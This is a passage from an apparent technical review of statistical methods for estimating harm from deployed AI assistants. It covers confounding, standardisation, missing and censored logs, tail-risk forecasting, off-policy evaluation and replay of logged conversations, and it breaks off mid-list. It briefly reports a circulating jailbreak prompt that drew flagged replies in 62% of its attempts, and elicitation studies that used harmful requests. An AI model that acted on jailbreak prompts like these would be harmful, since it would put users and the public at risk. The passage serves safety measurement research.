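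A model could also provoke its users into sending such messages. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, tested this possibility with the English conversations in the same dataset. Across 24 models, the share of conversations in which a user sent a harassing message varied thirteenfold. They then separated users' opening messages, sent before the model had replied, from later ones. The harassment rate ranged across models from 0.20% to 7.03% in opening messages and from 0.34% to 2.26% in later messages. The rate still varied more in opening messages after they removed duplicates.

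Most of the difference between models therefore came from who used them and what those people wanted when they started. The dataset does not mark which conversations came from the random pairings, so the team could not tell whether hostile people chose certain models or the same people wrote different prompts for them. An assistant that receives more hostile or explicit opening messages has more opportunities to respond badly, although harassment by users is not itself harm by the assistant.

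Comparing averages can reverse the direction of an association. Models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies, but within conversations, hostile messages followed 3.16% of replies with an apology and 1.66% of other replies. Zeng and colleagues suggest that better-trained models apologise more and attract calmer users. Neither pattern shows what would happen if a developer made a model apologise more.

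### Standardising to a common mix

Suppose two assistants are equally safe. Harm occurs in 1% of each assistant's personal conversations and 0.1% of its other conversations. Personal conversations make up 10% of the first assistant's traffic and 40% of the second's.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in personal conversations | 1% | 1% |
| Harm in other conversations | 0.1% | 0.1% |
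| Personal share of traffic | 10% | 40% |
| Raw harm rate | 0.19% | 0.46% |
| Rate if 25% of traffic were personal | 0.325% | 0.325% |

The second assistant's raw rate is more than twice as high, only because people bring it riskier conversations. Statisticians call this confounding. Standardisation removes it by calculating the harm separately for each type of conversation and averaging the results with the same weights for every assistant. For expected cumulative harm, the formula is:

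*H*<sub>std</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *H*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *H*<sub>*k*</sub> is the assistant's expected cumulative harm in conversations of type *k*, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is that type's share of the reference mix. An analyst can get the same result by weighting each conversation by its type's share of the reference mix divided by that type's share of the assistant's logs.

Standardisation works only if conversations of the same type are equally risky with each assistant, apart from what the assistant does. If the second assistant's personal conversations involve more suicidal users, a gap between the assistants will remain. The analyst also needs enough conversations of every type from every assistant, because weighting can't create data on users an assistant never had.

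The types should depend only on what was true before the assistant replied, such as the opening message. If one assistant turns homework questions into intimate conversations, classifying those whole conversations as personal and adjusting for that type would hide part of the harm the assistant causes.

Weighting also makes estimates less precise. To match the second assistant's mix, each of the first assistant's personal conversations needs a weight of 4 and every other conversation a weight of 0.67. By a standard approximation, 10,000 conversations weighted this way give estimates about as precise as 5,000 unweighted ones.

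The ranking of two assistants can depend on the reference mix when neither is safer for every type of conversation. If a third assistant's harm rate is 0.8% in personal conversations and 0.2% in others, it has a lower overall harm rate than the two in the table when more than a third of the mix is personal, and a higher one when less than a third is.

Random assignment can also balance differences that nobody has measured. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of its assistant and compare the harm in each group. The comparison is fair if the analyst counts everyone in their assigned group, including people who switch versions or stop using the assistant, and if one group's experience does not affect the other's. But companies cannot randomly assign each other's customers. A neutral website can randomise, as the LMSYS site did for some conversations, but its visitors may differ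 greatly from the people who use the products.

### Why ShareChat's toxicity rates don't rank the platforms

Yan and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers, the open model Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, on ShareChat. The table shows the percentage of replies each classifier labelled toxic, and the percentage of conversations with at least one such reply.

| Platform | Replies, Detoxify | Replies, OpenAI | Conversations, Detoxify | Conversations, OpenAI |
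|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Claude has the highest rate in the first column, the third highest in the second, the second highest in the third and the fourth highest in the last. The dataset includes only 946 Claude conversations, and Detoxify's 6.4% corresponds to about 240 replies from at most 45 conversations. A few long conversations could account for much of that rate.

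Perplexity has the best results in all four columns and Grok the worst in three, but this does not show that Perplexity is safer, because people use the two assistants differently. Perplexity conversations average 1.4 turns and Grok conversations 3.7, and 63% of requests to Perplexity are for information, compared with 43% for Grok. On every platform, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. The logs also cover different periods, with the Grok conversations starting in December 2024 and the ChatGPT ones in May 2023.

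Standardising by topic, length of opening message and date would remove some of these differences, but not the effect of users choosing which replies to share. If Grok users share replies because they are shocking and Perplexity users share them because they are useful, the platforms' rates will differ even if their assistants behave identically. Toxic language is also a poor measure of harm, because a reply can confirm a delusion in polite words.

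### Conversations that analysts never see

A company's own logs avoid the problem of public sharing but can have other gaps. Companies may delete temporary chats quickly, and contracts may prevent them from analysing business accounts. An analyst may also drop conversations with attachments because the judge can read only text.

Temporary chats probably include many of the topics people most want to hide, so leaving them out is likely to make an assistant look safer than it is. Business conversations are mostly routine, so leaving them out probably raises the measured average harm per conversation. This omission also hides harm to people who never use the assistant, such as job applicants it assesses unfairly. Dropping attachments may remove medical scans and screenshots of arguments with a partner, along with many harmless spreadsheets, so it is hard to predict whether measured harm would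 rise or fall.

These gaps affect comparisons when they differ between assistants. If only one company offers a temporary mode, its most sensitive conversations may be missing from its logs while its competitor's remain.

When nobody knows how the missing conversations differ from the logged ones, an analyst can still calculate bounds on the overall rate of harm. Suppose 20% of an assistant's conversations are missing and 0.2% of the rest are harmful. The overall rate is 0.16% if none of the missing conversations are harmful and 20.16% if all of them are. This range must include the true rate, but it is too wide to be useful.

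A more useful approach is to calculate how harmful the missing conversations would have to be to change the ranking of two assistants. If one assistant is missing 20% of its conversations and 0.2% of the rest are harmful, while a competitor with complete logs has a rate of 0.3%, the first is worse only if more than 0.7% of its missing conversations are harmful. That is 3.5 times the rate in the conversations it kept, and people who know the product can judge whether it is plausible. The same calculation works for expected cumulative harm, but bounding that harm also requires a limit on how much harm one conversation can contain.

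### Sampling turns, conversations or users

An analyst who can't score every conversation may sample them by picking turns at random, which makes a 20-turn conversation ten times as likely to appear as a two-turn one. If harm builds up in long conversations, the sample's average total harm per conversation will be too high. Weighting each sampled conversation by 1 divided by its number of turns corrects this.

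Choosing whether to sample conversations or users raises a similar problem. Suppose 95 light users have two conversations a month each, and five heavy users have 100 each. Harm occurs in 0.1% of the light users' conversations and 1% of the heavy users' conversations. Sampling conversations gives a harm rate of 0.75%, because heavy users account for most of them. Sampling users and then picking one conversation from each gives about 0.15%. If harm occurs independently in each conversation, 3.4% of users encounter it at least once during the month. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Estimating the expected harm per conversation requires sampling conversations.

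A few people can account for many of the harmful conversations in a log. In WildChat, one jailbreak prompt that circulated online appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, and the model gave a flagged reply to 62% of these attempts. Leaving out such users would underestimate the harm, but treating their attempts as independent would make the estimate look too precise.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each user's conversations as a group. If every user has *m* conversations and the correlation between the harm in any two of them is ρ, the variance of the average increases by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 68 conversations per user, the average in the Copilot sample described earlier, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 4.35, so 100,000 conversations carry about as much information as 23,000 independent ones. This method assumes that users are independent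 of each other and requires reliable user identifiers. LMSYS-Chat-1M has none, so Zeng and colleagues could cluster their main analysis only by conversation.

### When people leave and when records stop

When a user ends a conversation for good, the record of that conversation is complete. If the user left because of a rude reply, the assistant caused the conversation to be short, so expected cumulative harm should include it at its actual length. An assistant that upsets people immediately can therefore score better than one that keeps them talking through a long harmful exchange, because it does less harm within the conversation.

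Departures distort comparisons between early and late turns. Zeng and colleagues found that insults, threats and similar hostile messages became 63% more common between the second and twelfth user messages. To check whether departures explained this rise, they looked only at conversations with at least 12 user messages. In those, the rate more than doubled, from 0.53% to 1.25%, so departures had hidden part of the increase.

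Censoring occurs when the record stops but the conversation continues, for instance because the user moves to a temporary chat or data collection ends. Suppose 1,000 conversations reach the tenth turn, 100 with distressed users and 900 with calm ones. Half of the distressed users and a tenth of the calm ones then move to a chat the company doesn't log. On average, the rest of a distressed user's conversation contains 2 units of harm, and the rest of a calm user's contains none.

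The remaining logs cover 50 distressed and 810 calm users, whose later harm averages 0.12 units, compared with a true average of 0.20. Weighting for censoring recovers the true average by giving each remaining conversation a weight of 1 divided by its probability of staying in the log, so each distressed conversation counts as 2 and each calm one as 1.11.

The weights are right only if the log shows which users are distressed and the distressed users who moved are otherwise like those who stayed. If those who moved went on to suffer 4 units of harm each, the true average would be 0.30, but the weighted estimate would still be 0.20. Weighting also fails if everyone in some group moves, because nobody is left to represent them.

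A total calculated from logs misses most harm that happens in a later session or away from the assistant, so an assistant whose harm is delayed looks safer than one that does the same harm immediately. An analyst can recover some of the missing harm by linking each user's sessions and by running follow-up surveys. The surveys work if the people who answer resemble those who don't, which is doubtful when the harm includes withdrawing from other people.

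### Changes over time

Assistants and their users change over time, so logs from one period may not represent another. In WildChat's first two months, the classifiers flagged replies as toxic more often than users' messages. After June 2023, the share of toxic replies fell sharply. *WildChat* attributes this mainly to an OpenAI model update on 27 June. However, the researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October for lack of money, so the mix of models, and perhaps of users, changed at almost the same time.

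Older logs will overstate an assistant's current harm if its developer has since fixed the problems, and understate it if people have started to use the assistant for riskier things, such as emotional support instead of coding. Comparisons between assistants are safest when they use logs from the same weeks and keep model versions separate. Standardising each month to the same mix of opening messages can then help distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in its users, as long as messages of the same type remain equally risky.

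### How many conversations are enough

Even a representative sample may contain no examples of a rare harm. If a fraction *p* of conversations is harmful, the probability of finding none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. If 3,000 conversations contain no detected harm, the harmful rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations in a million. This limit assumes that the judge would have recognised the harm. If the conversations come from a few heavy users, they are not independent, and *n* should be the effective sample size, which is smaller.

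Ranking two assistants by harm rate takes many more conversations. An analyst needs about 235,000 independent conversations from each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

Long runs of harm also make expected cumulative harm harder to estimate. In the earlier example, assistant A escalates often but briefly, while assistant B escalates rarely but for a long time. With 1,000 conversations from each, the 95% interval would be about 0.11 to 0.17 for A and 0.30 to 0.68 for B. B's interval is about six times as wide because its average depends on roughly 48 of the 1,000 conversations.

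Stratified sampling can reduce how much an analyst has to read. The analyst first uses a quick filter to divide the logs into groups, or strata, then samples the risky group more heavily and weights the results to match the original proportions. Suppose a filter marks 10,000 of a million conversations as risky, and that 5% of these and 0.01% of the others are harmful. A simple random sample of 4,000 would contain two or three harmful conversations. Reading 2,000 from each group would uncover about 100 harmful conversations in the risky group alone. Each risky conversation in the sample represents five in the logs, and each of the others represents 495.

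The estimate is unbiased if the selection within each group is random, even if the filter is poor. But a poor filter leaves much of the harm in the large group, where each case found adds 495 to the estimate. In Zeng and colleagues' study, a person checked 29 user messages that neither of the team's two detectors had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment or harmful requests. If those 29 were typical, the detectors missed more cases than they flagged.

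### Estimating harm too rare to observe

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, a reweighting method that draws replies from a copy of the model whose internal activity has been altered to make harmful replies more likely. Each reply's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce a harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

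The same experiments showed that testing only one reply per prompt can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its most likely reply. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. However, the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most deployed assistants.

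*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's replies. The method searches for increasingly extreme behaviour in steps and multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so three steps of 10% each give 0.1%. Eshra and colleagues applied it to excessively long or repetitive replies. They generated prompts by converting random numbers into words, and they warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

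Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small sample of prompts to a much larger deployment. They give each prompt an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, their method assumes that, for the riskiest prompts:

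log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

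The main test used artificial requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes less compute than judging whole replies. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

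The test deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the samples, and both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' requests change.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks* used its more accurate probabilities to predict the worst case among unseen prompts, and the predictions were close. But its prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, split at random, so the sample contained other paraphrases of nearly every unseen prompt.

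*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum's mathematical analysis gives two main reasons why a forecast can be too low. The true scores may curve upwards away from the line, or the deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. No forecasting method can reliably correct for a missing kind of prompt if the common prompts carry no information about it. They therefore propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely, which a developer can do before release but an outside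 analyst cannot. An analyst with access to logs can instead search for rare kinds of conversation, such as those with users in a psychotic episode, and treat each kind as a separate stratum.

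## Judging one assistant from another's logs

An analyst may have the logs of one assistant, Y, and want to estimate the expected cumulative harm of another, X, perhaps before X's release. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. The oldest solution gives extra weight to the Y conversations that X would have been more likely than Y to produce. It needs no model of how people behave, and it estimates the harm X would do with Y's users, so differences between the two assistants' users don't distort the comparison. It can work for small changes to a single assistant, but it becomes unreliable in long conversations when the two assistants differ a lot.

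### Reweighting conversations

The probability of a whole conversation with X is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

*P*<sub>X</sub> = *P*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) × π<sub>X</sub>(*a*<sub>0</sub>|*s*<sub>0</sub>) × *P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>|*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) × π<sub>X</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>|*s*<sub>1</sub>) × …

The formula for Y has π<sub>Y</sub> in place of π<sub>X</sub>. The other factors describe the user, and they are the same in both formulas if a user who has read the same text responds in the same way whichever assistant wrote it. Dividing one formula by the other therefore cancels them:

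*w* = *P*<sub>X</sub> / *P*<sub>Y</sub> = Π<sub>*t*</sub> π<sub>X</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) / π<sub>Y</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The analyst applies importance sampling to whole conversations, multiplying each conversation's total harm by its weight *w* and averaging the results over Y's logs. A conversation that occurs with probability *P*<sub>Y</sub> then contributes *P*<sub>Y</sub> × (*P*<sub>X</sub>/*P*<sub>Y</sub>) = *P*<sub>X</sub> times its harm, as it would in X's own average.

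Suppose Y complies with a third of risky requests and refuses the rest, while X complies with two-thirds. The ratio is 2 for each request Y complied with and ½ for each one it refused. A conversation in which Y complied twice and refused once has a weight of 2 × 2 × ½, or 2.

### What has to be true

The method requires overlap, which means that Y must have some chance of giving any reply that X might give. If X sometimes recommends a dose and Y never does, Y's logs contain no information about the harm from X's dose recommendations, so the estimate leaves it out. The average weight can help detect missing overlap. It should be close to 1, but it tends towards 0.9 if 10% of X's conversations are ones that Y could never produce.

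The analyst also has to know how likely each logged reply was under both assistants. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token, which depend on the exact model version, hidden instructions and sampling settings. Outsiders rarely have all of these. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) notes that the probabilities are often unavailable through an API and that estimating them from other data can introduce errors. A filter that replaces some replies also changes the probabilities.

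Finally, the recorded state must include everything that influences both Y's reply and what happens next. Suppose Y remembers earlier chats that the log omits, and it suggests a helpline mainly to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts in those chats. Conversations with these users tend to contain more harm later on, so the estimate would make an assistant that suggests helplines more often look dangerous. Storing all of Y's input removes this problem, because Y's reply depends only on that input and on chance. The problem is harder to fix in hospital records, because doctors act on impressions that nobody writes down.

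### Why long conversations defeat the method

Even when all three assumptions hold, the weights can vary so much that the estimate is useless. In the example, the average squared weight per turn is ⅓ × 2² + ⅔ × (½)², or 1.5. If every turn is like this, the average squared weight of a conversation is about 58 after ten turns (1.5<sup>10</sup>) and about 3,300 after 20. For rare harm unrelated to the weights, the variance of the estimate grows by about the same factor. A log of 100,000 20-turn conversations would then be about as informative as 30 of X's own conversations.

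This happens because very few conversations have much effect on the estimate. After 20 turns, two-thirds of Y's conversations have a weight of 1/64 or less, while 0.4% account for two-thirds of the expected total weight. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of this estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps.

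Free text makes the problem far worse, since an assistant chooses among countless possible wordings instead of two replies. If the squared ratio averages only 1.02 per token, a single 200-token reply already has a variance factor of 52, almost as large as the factor for ten turns in the example. Ten such replies have a factor of more than 10<sup>17</sup>. Even if two assistants give the same advice, they may word it so differently that each is extremely unlikely to produce the other's exact text.

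Weights from real systems are just as extreme. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents on tasks such as online shopping and text-based household games. In some cases, one agent was a further-trained version of the other. When they replaced half of the new agent's actions with random ones, the weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

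### Keeping the weights small

A later reply cannot change harm that has already happened, so the analyst can weight the harm at each turn by the ratios up to that turn only:

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> *w*<sub>0:*t*</sub> *h*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *w*<sub>0:*t*</sub> is the product of the ratios from turn 0 to turn *t*. These per-decision weights leave the average unchanged. In the example, the variance factor falls from 3,300 to 7.6 for harm in the fifth turn but stays at 3,300 for harm in the twentieth, so the method helps least with harm that builds up slowly.

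Per-decision weights can even increase the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed a two-step example in which the variance rose from 0.12 to 0.24, because errors at the two steps partly cancelled under whole-conversation weights but not under per-decision weights.

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit itself. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, since the largest weights belong to the conversations most typical of X relative to Y. With 20 turns and a limit of 50, clipping affects the 0.4% of conversations that carry two-thirds of the weight. If every conversation contained one unit of harm, the clipped estimate would average 0.52 instead of 1. When no harm score is negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, so a high result is still informative.

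Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) explains that this weighted version is biased in small samples but has lower variance. In long conversations, though, one very large weight can dominate the sum, and the estimate then mostly reflects the harm in a single conversation.

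### Predicting the harm still to come

The analyst can avoid weights by fitting a model of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected harm from reply *a* in state *s* onwards if X writes all the later replies. Fitted Q evaluation does this in rounds. For each logged turn, the analyst adds the turn's harm score to the model's current prediction for the next state, averaged over the replies X would give there. The analyst then refits the model to predict these sums and repeats the process until the predictions settle.

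Long conversations no longer cause exploding weights, but the model has to estimate the harm of replies that Y never gave. Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, encountered a related problem when training a chatbot on logs from more than 40 dialogue models. Value models tend to overestimate replies that are rare in the logs, because training picks the reply with the highest estimate and so favours errors that are too high. Evaluation doesn't select replies this way, so the errors need not all go in one direction, but the logs still contain too few examples to correct them.

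A doubly robust estimator combines a fitted model with weights. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

*D*<sub>*t*</sub> = *V̂*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> [ *h*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Q̂*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) ]

*V̂* and *Q̂* are the model's predictions for X, and *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the ratio at turn *t*. Suppose the model predicts an average harm of 0.30 for X in the final turn of a conversation, and 0.25 for the reply that Y actually gave. If the judge scores that reply at 0.35 and the ratio is 2, the estimate is 0.30 + 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 0.50. When the reply probabilities are known, the estimate is correct on average even if the model is poor, but a good model keeps the errors that the ratios multiply small. When the ratios also have to be estimated, the estimate is correct on average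 if either the ratios or the model is right.

Jiang and Li also prove a limit that matters for conversations. If the state is the whole history and the analyst assumes nothing more about its structure, the variance of every unbiased estimator is at least

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> E[ *w*<sub>0:*t*−1</sub>² × Var(*V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)) ]

where Var(*V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)) is the uncertainty about future harm that comes from not knowing what the user will say next. The squared weights remain in the formula even with a perfect model of *Q*. An analyst can escape them only by accepting some bias or by assuming that different histories are alike.

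### Weighting states instead of conversations

If different histories can lead to the same state, the analyst can weight each turn by how much more often X reaches that state and gives that reply than Y does. In the earlier two-state example, B's conversations contain 0.49 escalated turns on average and A's contain 0.14. To estimate B's harm from A's logs, the analyst would count each escalated turn about 3.5 times, however long the conversation had lasted.

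The difficulty is finding this ratio without any of X's logs. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, do so without needing Y's reply probabilities, so the logs can even come from several unknown assistants. Let *d*<sub>X</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the discounted share of X's turns with state *s* and reply *a*, and let *d*<sub>Y</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the share of such turns in the logs. For any function *x*(*s*, *a*), consider:

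½ E<sub>Y</sub>[*x*²] − E<sub>X</sub>[*x*]

For each pair of state and reply, this is ½*d*<sub>Y</sub>*x*² − *d*<sub>X</sub>*x*, which is smallest when *x* = *d*<sub>X</sub>/*d*<sub>Y</sub>. Minimising the expression therefore produces the required weights, but its second average is over X's conversations, which the analyst doesn't have. Nachum and colleagues solve this by writing *x* as a difference between successive turns:

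*x*(*s*, *a*) = ν(*s*, *a*) − γE[ν(*s*′, *a*′)]

The intermediate values of ν cancel in the sum over a conversation, so E<sub>X</sub>[*x*] becomes (1 − γ)E[ν(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>)], which depends only on opening messages and X's first replies to them. The rest of the calculation uses logged turns and the replies X gives when shown the logged states.

DualDICE still requires overlap, meaning that every pair of state and reply that X produces must appear in the logs with a ratio below some fixed limit. It also requires γ to be less than 1, which gives late harm less weight in a sum that should count it in full. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a value model to this kind of state weighting, which greatly reduces the bias if either the ratio or the model is accurate.

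A more basic objection is that weighting states gains nothing if the state is the full conversation history. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, show that the ratio of state frequencies is then exactly the product of the earlier reply ratios, because only one path leads to each history. The method helps only if the analyst summarises the history, and the estimate will be biased if the summary omits something that affects later harm.

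### ENIGMA, the main test on dialogue

In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced ENIGMA, which adapts a later relative of DualDICE to conversations. They padded conversations to a fixed length and joined the end of each to the start of another, which removed the need for discounting. They estimated the weights with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, so that similar texts could receive similar weights even if no conversation occurred twice.

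One test used 24 agents that booked flights. Twenty people each held five conversations with every agent and scored them from 0 to 1. ENIGMA then estimated each agent's average score from the other 23 agents' logs. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the human scores. When each agent talked to a simulated customer instead, the correlation was 0.73. Some agents were very bad and easy to identify. Among the reasonably good ones, the correlations fell to 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulated customer.

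The other test used 29 chit-chat agents and ten human ratings of quality, such as how well an agent conversed. The average correlation was 0.97. It fell to 0.73 with a tenth of the data, and to 0.65 when the team excluded the logs of agents similar to the one they were evaluating. The 0.65 figure is the most relevant to comparing assistants from different companies.

The team chose similar agents because no off-policy method can work when the ratios are too large. They considered the human-to-human bookings in their dataset unsuitable as logs, since human agents almost never failed in the ways the software did. ENIGMA also treats the whole history as the state, so Zhang and Jiang's objection applies to it in principle. Its success must depend heavily on RoBERTa representing different texts as similar.

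ENIGMA uses only one score at the end of each conversation, so an analyst measuring cumulative harm can enter the conversation's total harm there. Rare harm is harder to estimate, because every flight-booking conversation had an informative score, whereas 2,400 conversations with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would contain two or three harmful ones. A high correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true scores, but their absolute level could still be wrong.

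### What has followed

Xiang and colleagues review off-policy methods for language models and find that recent studies mainly use them to train models or to evaluate rankings of replies. Their own method, OTROPE, evaluates single replies instead. It converts replies into embeddings and gives more weight to Y's human-labelled replies when they are close in meaning to X's. The weighted labels then correct the scores that small language models assign to X's replies.

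Xiang and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's reply to an opponent's. With one way of combining the small judges, the average error was 41 percentage points for importance sampling, 9 for a doubly robust estimator and 5 for OTROPE. The reply probabilities were unavailable, so the first two methods relied on a classifier's estimate of their ratios. OTROPE's matching by meaning is an improvement, but an error of five percentage points would hide any difference between assistants that seriously harm one user in 1,000. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

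Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested runs of many steps, though with software environments instead of people. They made weaker versions of agents for four kinds of task by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the agents' actions with random ones. They then used each method to rank the versions from another agent's logs. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true order over six comparisons.

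| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.82 |

The methods that use weights did badly even though the researchers gave them the logged agent's probabilities, which an outside analyst would seldom have. Some of the weighted version's apparent success came from ties between numbers too small for the computer to store. The best method was the team's own, which uses the logs to learn a model of how the environment responds, then lets the new agent act in that model. The equivalent for conversations would be a simulated user. Five of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, so the individual correlations are very uncertain. For one household-game agent, the 95% interval for the best method's correlation ran from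 −0.91 to 1.

### A health coach with eight kinds of reply

Overlap is much easier to achieve if the analyst records only the type of each reply, not its wording. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with an assistant that analysed data from wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

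Ozolcer and Bae described each reply by its tool (none, web search, running code or email) and its style (concise or detailed), which gives eight combinations. They estimated how likely the assistant was to choose each combination, then estimated how well other rules for choosing would have done. With so few options, at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded their clipping limit of 50. They weighted each turn separately instead of multiplying ratios over the conversation. This ignores how a reply changes later turns, and they do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value.

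Always using a tool had an average total score of 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. The total combined tool success, engagement and user satisfaction. Results varied widely between users, whom the researchers grouped by health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to cope). The table shows how much always using a tool changed the estimates compared with never using one.

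| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in tool success and engagement | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Users with low literacy and high self-efficacy did worse on both measures, and their satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower. An analyst who looked only at the average would have recommended a policy that served these users badly. "Harm" here means lower scores, not injury.

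A pilot this small can show little more than that such a pattern is possible. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had a single member, so a difference between groups may be a difference between individuals. The 95% intervals for the two policies overlap, running from 0.001 to 0.524 for always using a tool and from −0.045 to 0.198 for never using one. The better average for always using a tool also depends on how the researchers combined the scores. Before they applied different weights to users with high and low literacy, that policy scored lower on both tool success with engagement (0.229 against 0.328) and satisfaction (−0.654 against −0.623).

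The simplification also suits this study better than it would suit a comparison of two different assistants. Ozolcer and Bae kept the language model fixed and varied only its choices, so a concise reply with a web search came from the same model under every policy. If X and Y are different models, sorting their replies into "refuses", "complies" and "suggests help" assumes that replies of the same kind are equally harmful. They would not be if Y's medical advice were accurate and X's were not.

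A company testing a small change to its own assistant is in a much better position. Suppose the assistant adds a helpline message at random in half of the turns where a user seems distressed, and the company wants to know the effect of raising this to 60%. The company knows both probabilities exactly, and the average squared ratio is only 1.04 per turn. Over 20 such turns, the variance factor is 2.2, so 100,000 logged conversations would be about as informative as 46,000 new ones.

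## Replaying logged conversations with a different assistant

Replay tests how assistant X would respond in conversations that users had with assistant Y. The analyst cuts a logged conversation off after one of the user's messages, has X write the next reply, and has a judge score it. Off-policy evaluation, by contrast, estimates X's performance from the replies Y wrote. Replay requires access to X but no reply probabilities, and X can give replies that Y never would. Its main weakness is that it stops after one reply, because the log contains only what the user wrote back to Y.

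### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave after release. Their method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
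2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
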